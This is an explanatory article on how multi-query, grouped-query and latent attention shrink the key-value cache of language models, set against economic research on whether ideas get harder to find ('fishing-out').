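# Key-value cache savings from multi-query to sparse attention as a test of fishing-out

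## What is the key-value cache, and what would fishing-out mean for it?

A key-value cache stores results that a language model has already computed from earlier text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers one small piece at a time, and for each piece the model uses everything that came before, including the question, any attached documents, and the answer so far. It looks up the stored results for that text in the cache instead of processing it all again. The cache grows with the text. For a long document, it can take up more memory than the model itself, and the time needed to reread it limits how quickly and cheaply the model can write.

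Since 2019, researchers have published a series of designs that shrink the cache or let the model read less of it. These designs are useful for studying how the returns to research change over time, because cache size can be calculated from a few published dimensions of the model with little judgement. Economists use the term "fishing-out" for when the easy ideas in a field are found first and each further gain takes more research. Whether this has happened with the cache is a narrow question, but the answer bears on how much progress a given amount of AI research will produce in the years ahead.

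### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, one layer after another. Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Within a transformer layer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately, while attention uses information from other tokens, so only attention requires a record of the earlier text.

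For attention, the layer computes three new vectors from each token's current one, by multiplying it with matrices that the model learned in training. The query works like a search term. The key works like the label on a file, and the value like the contents of the file. To process a token, the layer compares its query with every key by a dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

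Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. When the model processes "it" in the sentence "Maria lent Tom her bicycle and he broke it", the query may match the key of "bicycle" far better than any other key. The output then consists mostly of the value of "bicycle".

A single set of weights averages different relations between tokens together. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran several attention computations in parallel in each layer, each with its own queries, keys and values, and joined the results. These computations are called attention heads, and the original arrangement is called multi-head attention (MHA). Their 2017 translation model had eight heads per layer, with 64 numbers in each key and each value. Large models today have many more heads and layers.

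The model can compute a token's keys and values once and keep them because they don't change when new text arrives. This follows from a rule that the transformer's designers needed for training. A model that could see the word it was supposed to predict would not learn to predict it, so the designers set the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Each token's keys and values therefore depend only on that token and earlier ones. The model doesn't need to store queries, because it uses each one only while processing that query's own token.

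### Prefill and decoding

In *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, Pope, Douglas and colleagues at Google (2022) split the work of answering a prompt into two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel, in a single pass through its layers, and fill the cache with their keys and values. In decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each, because each token depends on the one before. In *Fast Transformer Decoding*, Shazeer (2019) had already traced the slowness of decoding to reloading the keys and values at every step.

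Suppose a model has read 100,000 tokens and is about to write the next. In every layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for the newest token only, and adds the key and value to the cache. It then compares the query with all the stored keys and computes a weighted sum of all the stored values. At the next token, the existing keys and values are unchanged, but the new query gives the values different weights, so the model has to read the whole cache again. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever".

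Prefill and decoding strain the hardware in different ways. A chip keeps the cache and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) in its main memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units to use them. During prefill, each weight that the chip loads serves every token of the prompt, so the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that during decoding, the chip loads the weights for a single token, uses them once, and leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle. Engineers therefore call prefill compute-bound and decoding memory-bound. A textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), says decoding is memory-bound because it accesses the cache frequently.

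Companies can reduce the problem by serving many users in one batch, so that each loading of the weights produces a token for every user. Batching doesn't help with the cache, because each user has a different text and therefore a different cache, so the amount of cache to read grows in proportion to the batch size.

### How large the cache gets

The memory that each token adds to the cache is a product of four factors:

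bytes per token = layers that store a cache × entries per token × numbers per entry × bytes per number

An entry is whatever a layer stores for one position in the text. Under multi-head attention, every layer stores one entry for every token, with a key and a value for each head. All comparisons use an illustrative reference model with 80 layers, 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number.

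| Factor | Reference model, multi-head attention | How a design can lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that store a cache | 80 | Give some layers a memory of fixed size |
| Entries per token | 1 | Merge several tokens into one entry |
| Numbers per entry | 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 | Share keys and values between heads, or store a short vector in their place |
| Bytes per number | 2 | Store each number less precisely |

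The product is 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or 2.62 MB per token. A text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs 262 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the cache for one such text would fill more than three of these chips, and the model would need additional memory.

Those dimensions match Meta's Llama-3-70B. Ganjihal (2026), in *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference*, does the same calculation for 128,000 tokens and gets 336 GB. The figure is hypothetical, since the real Llama-3-70B shares keys and values between heads and stores an eighth as much. But developers have built large models with full multi-head attention, such as Meta's earlier Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers and 40 heads and stores 0.82 MB per token by Singh's count. Pope and colleagues calculated that a multi-head model with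 more than 500 billion parameters would need a 3 TB cache, three times the size of its parameters, to serve 512 users with 2,048 tokens (a few pages) each.

Every design that shrinks the cache lowers one or more of the four factors, and a recent model, Kimi-Linear, shows how far they can be lowered together. Only 7 of its 27 layers keep a cache that grows with the text; the other 20 use a fixed-size memory. Each entry in the 7 layers has 576 numbers, so *KV-LTM* (2026) calculates 7 × 576 × 2 = 8,064 bytes per token. Model size is a poor guide to cache size. MiniCPM3-4B has about a twelfth as many parameters as Kimi-Linear, but the same calculation gives 35,712 bytes per token because all 62 of its layers store a cache.

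Because the factors multiply, it is convenient to count savings in halvings, which add up. A twofold cut is one halving, a fourfold cut is two, and an eightfold cut is three. Singh gives an example that goes beyond the design of attention. Storing numbers in 2 bits instead of the usual 16 gives three halvings, discarding half of the tokens gives one, and letting four requests share a common text gives two. The total is six halvings, a 64-fold cut. Losses in quality do not combine as simply, so engineers have to test each combination.

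Some savings come from managing memory better, without changing the number of bytes stored per token. Older serving software reserved enough memory for the longest answer a user might receive, which wasted 60 to 80 per cent of the cache memory, according to figures Singh cites. Paging, which allocates memory in small blocks as the text grows, cut the waste to below 4 per cent. This at least doubled the usable memory without any change to attention.

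### Memory held, memory read and arithmetic

A smaller cache saves money in more than one way, so it helps to distinguish memory held, memory read and arithmetic. Memory held is the space the cache occupies, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once and how long their texts can be. Memory read is the amount of data the chip must move at each decoding step, which limits how fast the model writes. Arithmetic is the number of multiplications and additions that attention requires.

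At 100,000 tokens, the reference model holds a 262 GB cache and reads all of it for each new token. By Singh's formula, attention needs 4 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 100,000 operations per token, or 262 billion, which is one operation for each byte read. An H100 can read 3.35 TB per second and perform about 990 trillion operations per second. If four H100s split the cache evenly, reading it takes about 20 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

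The gap between how much data the cache holds and how much the chips read from it widens over a long answer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, treats capacity and read traffic as separate demands for this reason. If the reference model writes 1,000 tokens after a prompt of 100,000, its cache grows by 1 per cent, to 265 GB. Over the same 1,000 steps, the chips read about 263 TB. The cache's size is proportional to the length of the text by Ganjihal's own formula, although he describes its growth as quadratic. The total amount of data read over an answer grows faster than the length of the text.

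A model that stores fewer bytes in its cache also reads fewer. A model can also store everything but read only selected tokens at each step, which reduces reading without reducing the memory held. Singh makes this point about Quest, which selects blocks of the cache for each query and so eases the demand on bandwidth but not on capacity. Such a method leaves all four factors of the size formula unchanged, so comparing only bytes per token would miss the saving.

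The speed-up from a given cache saving depends on how much else the chip has to read. Singh calculated the maximum speed-up when Llama-3-70B stores its cache in 2 bits per number, an eightfold cut, and serves a single user on a newer Nvidia chip, the B200. At 128,000 tokens the maximum is 1.25-fold, because reading the 140 GB of weights still takes most of the time. At 512,000 tokens it is 1.91-fold. Speed-ups from different methods also do not multiply. At 512,000 tokens, discarding half the tokens gives 1.37-fold alone and 2.05-fold when combined with 2-bit storage, less than the 2.6-fold that multiplying them would give. Papers can therefore report very different speed-ups for equal memory savings, so bytes per token, together with the share of the cache that the model reads, give a fairer comparison.

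### The economics of running out of ideas

In the simplest economic models of research, the growth rate of a technology is proportional to the number of people working on it. A team of constant size then delivers the same percentage improvement every year, indefinitely. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the American record did not fit. Research effort had grown enormously, while economic growth had stayed level or slowed. Jones, and after him Samuel Kortum and Paul Segerstrom, proposed models in which progress makes further progress harder. With an allowance for duplicated work, their law of motion reads:

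growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, S is the research effort and α is a constant. For the key-value cache, A can stand for efficiency, measured as the number of tokens that fit into a given amount of memory. Halving the bytes per token doubles A.

The exponent β determines whether there is fishing-out. If β is zero, A drops out of the right-hand side, and the same team achieves the same percentage gain each year however far the field has come. If β is above zero, A^(−β) shrinks as A rises, so the same team's percentage gain gets smaller. For example, if β is one third, then after three halvings A is eight times its starting level, and since the cube root of eight is two, the same team improves the technology at half its original rate. β could also be negative, which would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

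The law implies that if research effort S stays constant, each doubling of efficiency A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The pace can hold steady if effort rises, provided that λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles yearly progress, for instance because several teams pursue the same idea. Crowding is easy to confuse with fishing-out, because when many researchers enter a field quickly, progress per researcher drops even if β is zero and plenty of good ideas remain. This confusion is a real concern for research on language models, which has suddenly drawn a lot of attention.

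### The evidence from computer chips

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues studied chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole. Chips are the cleanest case, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for almost half a century, as Moore's law describes. That is a growth rate of roughly 35 per cent a year. To measure the effort behind it, the economists added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gave them an "effective number of researchers", the number of people the money could have hired.

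The number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at about the same rate. Progress per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year. The *American Economic Review* version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) still reports that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

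When a field progresses fast, its measured research productivity can fall a long way even if fishing-out is mild. Chips had an 18-fold decline, yet the β that Bloom and colleagues derive for them is only 0.2, the lowest positive value among their cases, compared with 3.4 for the economy as a whole. A β of 0.2 means that each doubling takes about 15 per cent more effort than the last. Chips went through some 21 doublings in the period, and 15 per cent compounded 21 times comes to nearly 20-fold, close to the measured 18-fold change. The industry could make that much progress because it kept expanding its research.

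The other cases vary more than the paper's title suggests. Research productivity for cotton rose on one of the two measures, which gives a negative β. In cancer research, productivity increased considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then declined. The economists conclude that in some fields ideas may get easier to find at first and harder later. The modern effort to shrink the key-value cache is only seven years old, so it may be in such an early phase.

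### Does falling productivity mean harder ideas?

Critics have mostly accepted these figures and disputed what they mean. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, responded to an early draft that put the increase in chip researchers at 25-fold. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so he wasn't surprised that it would need 25 times as many people as the first. He found it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, illustrates the same dispute with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year while research stayed roughly constant. Progress was therefore steady in bushels, but the annual growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent.

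This objection has less force for the cache than for corn, because whether absolute gains shrink or grow depends on how they are measured. The first halving of the reference model's cache saves 1.31 MB per token and the fourth saves only 0.16 MB, so the gains shrink when measured in memory. But they grow when measured by how many tokens fit into 100 GB, since the first halving adds room for 38,000 tokens and the fourth for 305,000. Proportional savings are the same by either measure, which makes them the sensible unit here even for someone who shares DeLong's doubts about economic growth.

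Clancy also reports two complaints about the choice of measure. The first is that a measure can be too narrow. Transistor density is only one way to improve a chip, and much research has gone into others, such as energy efficiency. Bytes per token has the same problem, since researchers may turn from storing less to reading less, and progress would then seem to stop. The second complaint is that technology advances mainly when something new replaces the old, as cars replaced horses. Bloom and colleagues tried to address this with data on firms and the whole economy, where new kinds of product count as progress, and found falling productivity there as well. Bytes per token can capture much of this replacement, because a new type of attention with a smaller cache counts as a saving.

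Measured research productivity could also fall because some organisations became worse at research, even if ideas were as plentiful as ever. The blog Nintil raises this possibility about Intel. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity in chips fell by a factor of between 8 and 352, depending on which research spending they include. The highest figures come from counting only Intel, or only Intel and its rival AMD, partly because Intel had just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending in 1971, which makes its later growth look enormous. Productivity fell under every way of counting, but the size of the fall depends heavily on whose spending is included, and nobody keeps separate accounts for research on the key-value cache.

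The most recent challenge concerns how ideas are put to use. In 2025 the magazine Asterisk presented work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who compared firms' research spending with their patents. Patents per research dollar had not fallen since 1977, and breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled. On this reading, inventors are as productive as ever, but markets have become worse at rewarding and spreading what they invent. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, but the argument does show that slow growth in output is weak evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The cache largely avoids this problem, because a better design has a smaller cache whether or not any company makes money from it.

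Clancy finds wide agreement that constant proportional progress has usually taken more and more research, but no agreement on why. Each further gain may be naturally harder to achieve, or research institutions may have changed for the worse. Fishing-out would lower measured research productivity, but other causes can lower it too.

### Three signs to look for

If researchers are fishing out the key-value cache, each new design should shrink it by a smaller proportion than the last. For example, one design might halve the cache three times over, the next twice, and the one after that once. The dates of the designs matter too, because a field that moves from rare large steps to frequent small ones may be progressing as fast as before.

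Longer waits for savings of equal size are therefore a better sign of fishing-out. But they can mislead, because progress also slows when researchers lose interest in a problem or when caches are so small that other bottlenecks matter more.

Rising research effort per saving is the sign closest to what β describes, and the hardest to measure. People, experiments and computing time all count as effort, and companies publish little about any of them. The stronger the fishing-out, the easier this sign would be to see. With a β of one and no crowding, each halving would take twice the effort of the one before, which should show up even in rough data. With a β of 0.2, as in chips, the effort per halving would double only after five halvings, which could easily be missed in a short record.

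## What did sharing keys and values between attention heads save?

When attention heads share keys and values, a layer has fewer of them to store. In multi-query attention (MQA), which Shazeer proposed in 2019, all the heads in a layer share one set. This cuts the reference model's cache 64-fold, from 2,621,440 bytes per token to 40,960. In 2023, other researchers at Google proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of heads shares a set. With eight groups (GQA-8), the reference model stores 327,680 bytes per token. That is eight times as much as with MQA, but most developers have preferred GQA.

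### How much reading does each calculation need?

Shazeer started by counting how many numbers a chip has to read from memory for each arithmetic operation. Consider one attention layer in a model that is writing b texts at once. Each text is n tokens long, and the model represents each token by a vector of d numbers. At every decoding step, the chip reads the layer's weight matrices, which hold about d² numbers and serve the whole batch. It also reads the cached keys and values, about n × d numbers for each text, or bnd in total. The arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying the newest vector of each text by the weight matrices, which takes about bd² operations. Leaving out constant factors such as 2 or 4, the ratio of reading to arithmetic is:

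(bnd + d²) / bd² = n/d + 1/b

Increasing the batch size shrinks the 1/b term, which comes from the weights, but doesn't change the n/d term, because that comes from the cache.

In the reference model, d is 64 × 128 = 8,192. For a text of 8,192 tokens, n/d is therefore 1, so the chip reads about one number per operation during decoding. When a model processes many tokens in parallel, as in training or prefill, Shazeer's count gives a ratio of about 1/k, where k is the length of a key, or 1/128 for the reference model. Decoding therefore requires over a hundred times as much reading per operation.

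Shazeer mentioned other ways to reduce n/d, such as limiting the length of the text or letting the model look only at nearby tokens. He proposed multi-query attention, which keeps separate queries for each head but stores only one key and one value per token. Multi-head attention stores a key and a value for each head, or 64 of each per token in the reference model. With multi-query attention, each of the 64 heads still compares its own query with the keys and computes its own weights for the earlier tokens, but all 64 use the same keys and average the same values.

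With h heads, sharing divides the amount of cache to read by h. The ratio becomes:

n/(dh) + 1/b

For the text of 8,192 tokens, the cache term falls from 1 to 1/64. There is also a 1/d term, but it is too small to matter. The amount of arithmetic stays the same because there are still 64 queries to compare with every key.

Shazeer's formula assumes that n is no larger than d. In longer texts, comparing queries with keys takes up a growing share of the arithmetic, and the ratio levels off. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, give the limits in operations per byte read. Multi-head attention performs about one operation per byte, and sharing raises this to the number of query heads that use each key. On the reference model, that number is 8 for GQA-8 and 64 for multi-query attention. An H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes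 to read a byte, so even multi-query attention leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

### What Shazeer's experiments found

The main experiment was English-to-German translation. The baseline transformer had 211 million parameters and 8 heads per layer, so sharing cut its cache eightfold, or by three halvings. Sharing also removed seven of every eight key and value matrices, so Shazeer widened the feed-forward networks to bring the total back to 211 million parameters and keep the comparison fair.

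The decoder, the part of the model that writes the translation, took 46 microseconds per token with multi-head attention and 3.8 with multi-query attention. This twelvefold speed-up is larger than the eightfold cut in the cache, and Shazeer doesn't explain the difference. Each text was only 128 tokens long, but reading the cache still dominated because the chip processed 128 texts per core, which made n/d 0.125 and 1/b 0.008 in Shazeer's formula. With beam search, in which the model develops four candidate translations in parallel, the time fell from 203 to 32 microseconds per token, a sixfold gain. Training time barely changed, from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token, as expected for work that the chip does in parallel.

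Shazeer also tried limiting part of the decoder's attention to the current token and the 31 before it. On its own, this halved decoding time from 46 to 23 microseconds. Combined with multi-query attention, it only cut the time from 3.8 to 3.3 microseconds, because multi-query attention had already eliminated most of the time spent reading the cache.

The loss in quality was small. On the development set, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.7 to 26.5. On the test set with beam search, the multi-query model scored slightly higher, 28.5 against 28.4.

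A simpler way to shrink the cache is to use fewer or smaller heads. Shazeer trained models with one head of 128 numbers, two of 64, four of 32 and eight of 16. All of these store 128 numbers per key, as the multi-query model does, so comparing them with it shows what sharing adds at a fixed cache size. They scored between 25.8 and 26.2 BLEU on the development set, a loss of 0.5 to 0.9 points, compared with a loss of 0.2 for the multi-query model.

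Language models gave a similar result. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better. Shazeer's multi-head model, with 192 million parameters, had a perplexity of 29.9. Multi-query attention raised it to 30.2, while the models with fewer or smaller heads had perplexities between 30.9 and 31.2. Having many different queries seems to matter more than having many different keys and values.

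### Why one shared set caused trouble in large models

Google used multi-query attention in PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, but the design is poorly suited to the way companies run such models. A large model needs several chips, and engineers usually divide each attention layer between them by heads. With 64 heads and eight chips, each chip handles eight heads and stores only their keys and values. When all the heads share one set of keys and values, that set can't be divided by head, so every chip needs its own copy.

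Pope and colleagues calculated the longest text that PaLM could handle on 64 chips while serving 128 users, with 30 per cent of the memory set aside for the cache. A multi-head version could handle 1,320 tokens, but the multi-query version, with a copy of the shared keys and values on each chip, could handle only 660. It did worse because copying cancelled the benefit of sharing and its single head was twice as large, with 256 numbers per key instead of 128.

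They divided the cache by user, so that each chip held the complete cache for some of the texts. This raised the limit to 43,000 tokens. The chips had to exchange more data at each step, but only the small vectors of the newest token, which took far less time than reading extra copies of the cache.

Meta's engineers considered the same solution for their own models but rejected it. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that it works only when the batch has more texts than there are chips, that it complicates the service, and that the extra communication isn't always worthwhile. They planned to run their largest models on eight chips, dividing the attention layers by heads. Each chip would then need its own copy of the shared head, so multi-query attention would use as much memory as GQA-8.

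In the reference model, eight copies of a 40,960-byte entry take up 327,680 bytes, the same amount that GQA-8 stores without copying. Each chip holds one set of keys and values in either case, but under GQA-8 the eight sets are different, so the model can store more information in the same memory. For a text of 100,000 tokens, each chip would hold 4.1 GB, which an H100 would read in about 1.2 milliseconds.

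This equality depends on the number of chips. On four chips, each one holds two of the eight sets under GQA-8, so reading takes 2.4 milliseconds, while under multi-query attention it still takes 1.2. On a single chip, reading takes eight times as long under GQA-8 as under multi-query attention. Multi-query attention therefore keeps more of its advantage in small models that run on one or a few chips.

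Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *GQA* that larger models usually have more heads, so sharing a single set of keys and values is a harsher cut for them. Sharing one set cut the cache eightfold in Shazeer's translation model but would cut it 64-fold in the reference model. Grouped-query attention lets developers choose the number of groups, so they can keep the reduction at eightfold as models grow.

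Ainslie and colleagues also had difficulty training with one shared set of keys and values. They trained several versions of T5-Large, a Google model that turns one text into another, with multi-query attention from the start. All of them had frequent spikes in the training loss, and training broke down immediately when the researchers moved on to tasks with long inputs. Models converted to multi-query attention later were more stable, but their results still varied a lot between runs. Converted grouped-query models appeared stable, so the researchers did not look further into the cause of the multi-query instability. PaLM, a large multi-query model, was trained successfully, so this evidence is specific to T5 and its training recipe.

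### Converting a trained model

Ainslie and colleagues proposed both grouped-query attention and a way to give existing models a smaller cache, because training a second model from scratch just for speed is expensive.

Each head in a trained multi-head model has one matrix that produces its keys and another that produces its values. To convert the reference model to GQA-8, one would divide its 64 heads into eight groups of eight, then average the key matrices in each group, number by number, and likewise the value matrices. This is called mean-pooling. In tests on T5-Large, methods worked better the more of the original model they preserved: mean-pooling did best, followed by keeping just one of the original heads, then starting with random numbers.

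The averaged keys don't quite suit the queries each head has learned, so the model needs further training on its original data. Ainslie and colleagues used 5 per cent of the original number of training steps, which took about 600 chip-days. A GQA-8 model gave reasonable results straight after the averaging, but a multi-query model needed the further training before it was useful. Increasing the further training from 5 to 10 per cent brought only small gains.

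Two heads can store similar information in different coordinates, and plain averaging then blurs both. To fix this, Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, first rotate the heads' coordinates so that the heads resemble each other as closely as possible, which makes them easier to merge. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged, so this step does not alter what the model computes.

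### What grouped-query attention recovered

Ainslie and colleagues tested the converted models on summarisation, translation and question answering. They changed only the attention in T5-XXL's decoder, and included the smaller T5-Large for comparison.

| Model | Attention | Seconds per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | Multi-head | 0.37 | 46.0 |
| T5-XXL | Multi-head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
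| T5-XXL | Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |
| T5-XXL | GQA-8 | 0.28 | 47.1 |

Multi-query attention made T5-XXL about six times as fast but lowered its score by 0.6 points, half of its 1.2-point advantage over T5-Large. GQA-8, which uses eight sets of keys and values instead of one, took 0.04 seconds longer per sample than multi-query attention. It was still more than five times as fast as the original model and scored only 0.1 points lower.

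Differences this small need some caution because the average combines different kinds of scores and the results varied by task. The multi-query model, for example, scored best on translation. The researchers call the measure they used for summaries flawed. They also didn't train a grouped-query T5-XXL from scratch, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the design and the conversion.

Meta's experiment for *Llama 2* fills part of this gap, because the engineers trained models from scratch and used the type of transformer that chatbots run on. They compared the three kinds of attention in models with 30 billion parameters, and widened the feed-forward networks to make up for the matrices that sharing removes. The grouped-query model did about as well as the multi-head model on most tests and better than the multi-query model on average. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the scores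 were 75.1 for multi-head, 74.5 for multi-query and 75.4 for grouped-query attention. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, they were 28.0, 26.5 and 26.9, so grouped-query attention recovered only part of the loss on that test.

Smaller caches also let the model serve more users. With 2,000 tokens of context per user, Meta's multi-head model ran out of memory at 128 users, while its multi-query and grouped-query models still ran. Those two models had very similar speeds because Meta copied the multi-query model's shared head to all eight chips.

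On the reference model, the three designs compare as follows:

| Attention | Sets of keys and values per layer | Bytes per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Halvings from multi-head attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 64 | 2,621,440 | 262 GB | 0 |
| Multi-query | 1 | 40,960 | 4.1 GB | 6 |
| GQA-8 | 8 | 327,680 | 32.8 GB | 3 |

Moving from multi-query attention to grouped-query attention with eight groups (GQA-8) doubled the cache three times, measured in bytes per token. Researchers deliberately enlarged it to recover quality and to make better use of several chips. A chart of cache sizes by date would count this as negative progress, although the later design was more useful for most large models. But many models had never used multi-query attention, and Ainslie and colleagues give T5 and Meta's first LLaMA as examples. For developers coming from multi-head attention, GQA-8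 halved the cache three times.

### Who adopted each design

Besides PaLM, multi-query attention appeared mainly in smaller models, such as *SantaCoder* (2023), a 1.1-billion-parameter model for writing computer code. Its developers found that multi-query attention performed slightly worse than multi-head attention, but their multi-head model had an advantage because it was larger, with 1.3 billion parameters. They thought the faster decoding might be worth the drop in performance.

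In the Falcon models, the number of sets of keys and values depended on model size. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the 7-billion-parameter model has one set, while the 40- and 180-billion-parameter models have eight. The developers used one set for each chip they split a layer across. They developed this design at the same time as Ainslie and colleagues, who also credit Markus Rabe with developing grouped-query attention independently.

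Meta chose grouped-query attention for the versions of Llama 2 with 34 and 70 billion parameters. It kept the design for Llama 3. By Ganjihal's count, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has eight sets of keys and values and stores 4,096 bytes per token in each layer, the same as the reference model under GQA-8. Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, calls grouped-query attention the new standard replacement for multi-head attention, and lists versions of Llama 4, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small among the models that use it. He says it is popular because it saves a lot of memory and is easy to implement. Some developers still choose it over newer designs, as MiniMax did for its M2.5 model in 2026.

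### Was eight the right number?

Developers settled on eight sets of keys and values partly because that number suited servers with eight chips, but later experiments suggest that other choices can be better. In *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied both model size and the number of heads to find the model that needs the least memory and arithmetic to reach a given quality at a given text length. For texts of 128,000 tokens, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, 8 query heads and one set of keys and values matched the quality of a smaller model with 32 query heads and eight sets. The larger model needed 51 per cent less memory and 58 per cent less arithmetic, because at that length it saved more on attention than its additional parameters required.

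This supports using multi-query attention for long texts, but only at certain levels of quality. When Chen and colleagues set a more demanding target, the most efficient design again had eight sets of keys and values for texts of 128,000 tokens, and 32 for texts of 8,000. They tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, so the best choice for much larger models is uncertain. They also found that adding query heads improved a model more than adding the same number of keys and values, which agrees with Shazeer's 2019 results.

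That may be why grouped-query models sometimes beat multi-head models. In *Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a GQA-8 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 56.9 per cent on eight tests, against 56.7 per cent for multi-head attention. Both had the same number of attention parameters, but in GQA-8 the parameters saved on keys and values went into more query heads, 32 instead of 20.

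Reducing the number of key-value sets from eight to two, with no other change, lowered quality by one per cent at 1.7 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues avoided this loss by changing how the model learns its queries. During training, the model computes half the usual number of query heads and uses additional matrices to make two versions of each, one for each set of keys and values. It also learns to mix the heads' outputs. After training, engineers can fold the extra matrices into the existing ones, which leaves an ordinary grouped-query model with two sets. At 4 billion parameters, this model averaged 57.7 per cent, better than GQA-8, and needed a quarter of the cache. On the reference model, two sets would take 81,920 bytes per token, twice as much as multi-query attention.

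## How does latent attention shrink the cache further?

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores one short vector per token in each layer and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced MLA in 2024 with its DeepSeek-V2 model. With vectors of the length DeepSeek uses, the reference model stores 92,160 bytes per token, 28 times less than with multi-head attention and 3.6 times less than with GQA-8. Multi-query attention stores even less, but all its heads share the same keys and values, whereas MLA gives each head its own.

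### How one vector replaces many keys and values

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the design for a model with 128 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value. Under multi-head attention, each layer of this model would store 32,768 numbers per token. Instead, the layer takes the token's current vector h, which has 7,168 numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix that shortens it to 512. This step is the down-projection, and its result is the latent vector c:

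c = W_down h

Two larger matrices, the up-projections, expand the latent vector into keys and values for all 128 heads:

keys = W_K c  and  values = W_V c

Training adjusts all these matrices together, so it determines both what the 512 numbers keep and how each head uses them. However, the 32,768 numbers can vary in only 512 independent ways, because the model computes them from the same short vector. This restriction does little harm if keys and values are highly redundant. Zadouri and colleagues cite measurements that support such redundancy for keys, where a few directions capture almost all the variation.

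Grouped-query attention also limits how much keys can vary, but more rigidly, because all heads in a group must use the same keys. In latent attention, each head has its own part of the up-projection and can draw on any part of the latent vector.

### Why decoding doesn't need the full keys

Rebuilding the keys at every decoding step would save memory but take a lot of arithmetic. For a single head in DeepSeek-V3, expanding one latent vector into a key takes 128 × 512 = 65,536 multiplications. With 100,000 tokens in the cache, that comes to 6.6 billion multiplications per head and layer for every new token.

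The model can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. With ordinary numbers, q × (u × c) equals (q × u) × c, and the same holds for matrices. If U is one head's part of the key up-projection and q is its query, then:

qᵀ(U c) = (Uᵀq)ᵀ c

On the left, the model expands every cached vector c into a key and compares it with the query. On the right, it converts the query once, from 128 numbers to 512, and compares the result directly with the cached vectors. Both methods give the same scores, but the second cuts the multiplications from 6.6 billion to about 51 million. Engineers call this folding, or absorbing, the up-projection into the query.

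The same trick works for values. The model can compute the weighted sum of the latent vectors and then expand that sum, which gives the same result as expanding every vector before adding them up.

Decoding then works like multi-query attention with a wider cache entry. All 128 heads use different queries but share a single stored vector per token. Multi-query attention needs a separate key and value, but here the latent vector serves as both, so the chip reads it only once.

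### A separate key for position

Folding conflicts with the way most language models represent word order. The dot product of a query and a key doesn't depend on the positions of the two tokens, so without further information attention can't easily tell "Maria lent Tom her bicycle" from "Tom lent Maria her bicycle". Rotary position encoding adds this information by grouping the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotating each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the score only through the difference between the query's and key's angles, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

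*Towards Economical Inference* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows why this prevents folding. If R is the rotation for the distance between two tokens, the score becomes qᵀ R U c. R is between the query and the up-projection U, and it differs for each distance, so the model could no longer convert the query once and use it for the whole text.

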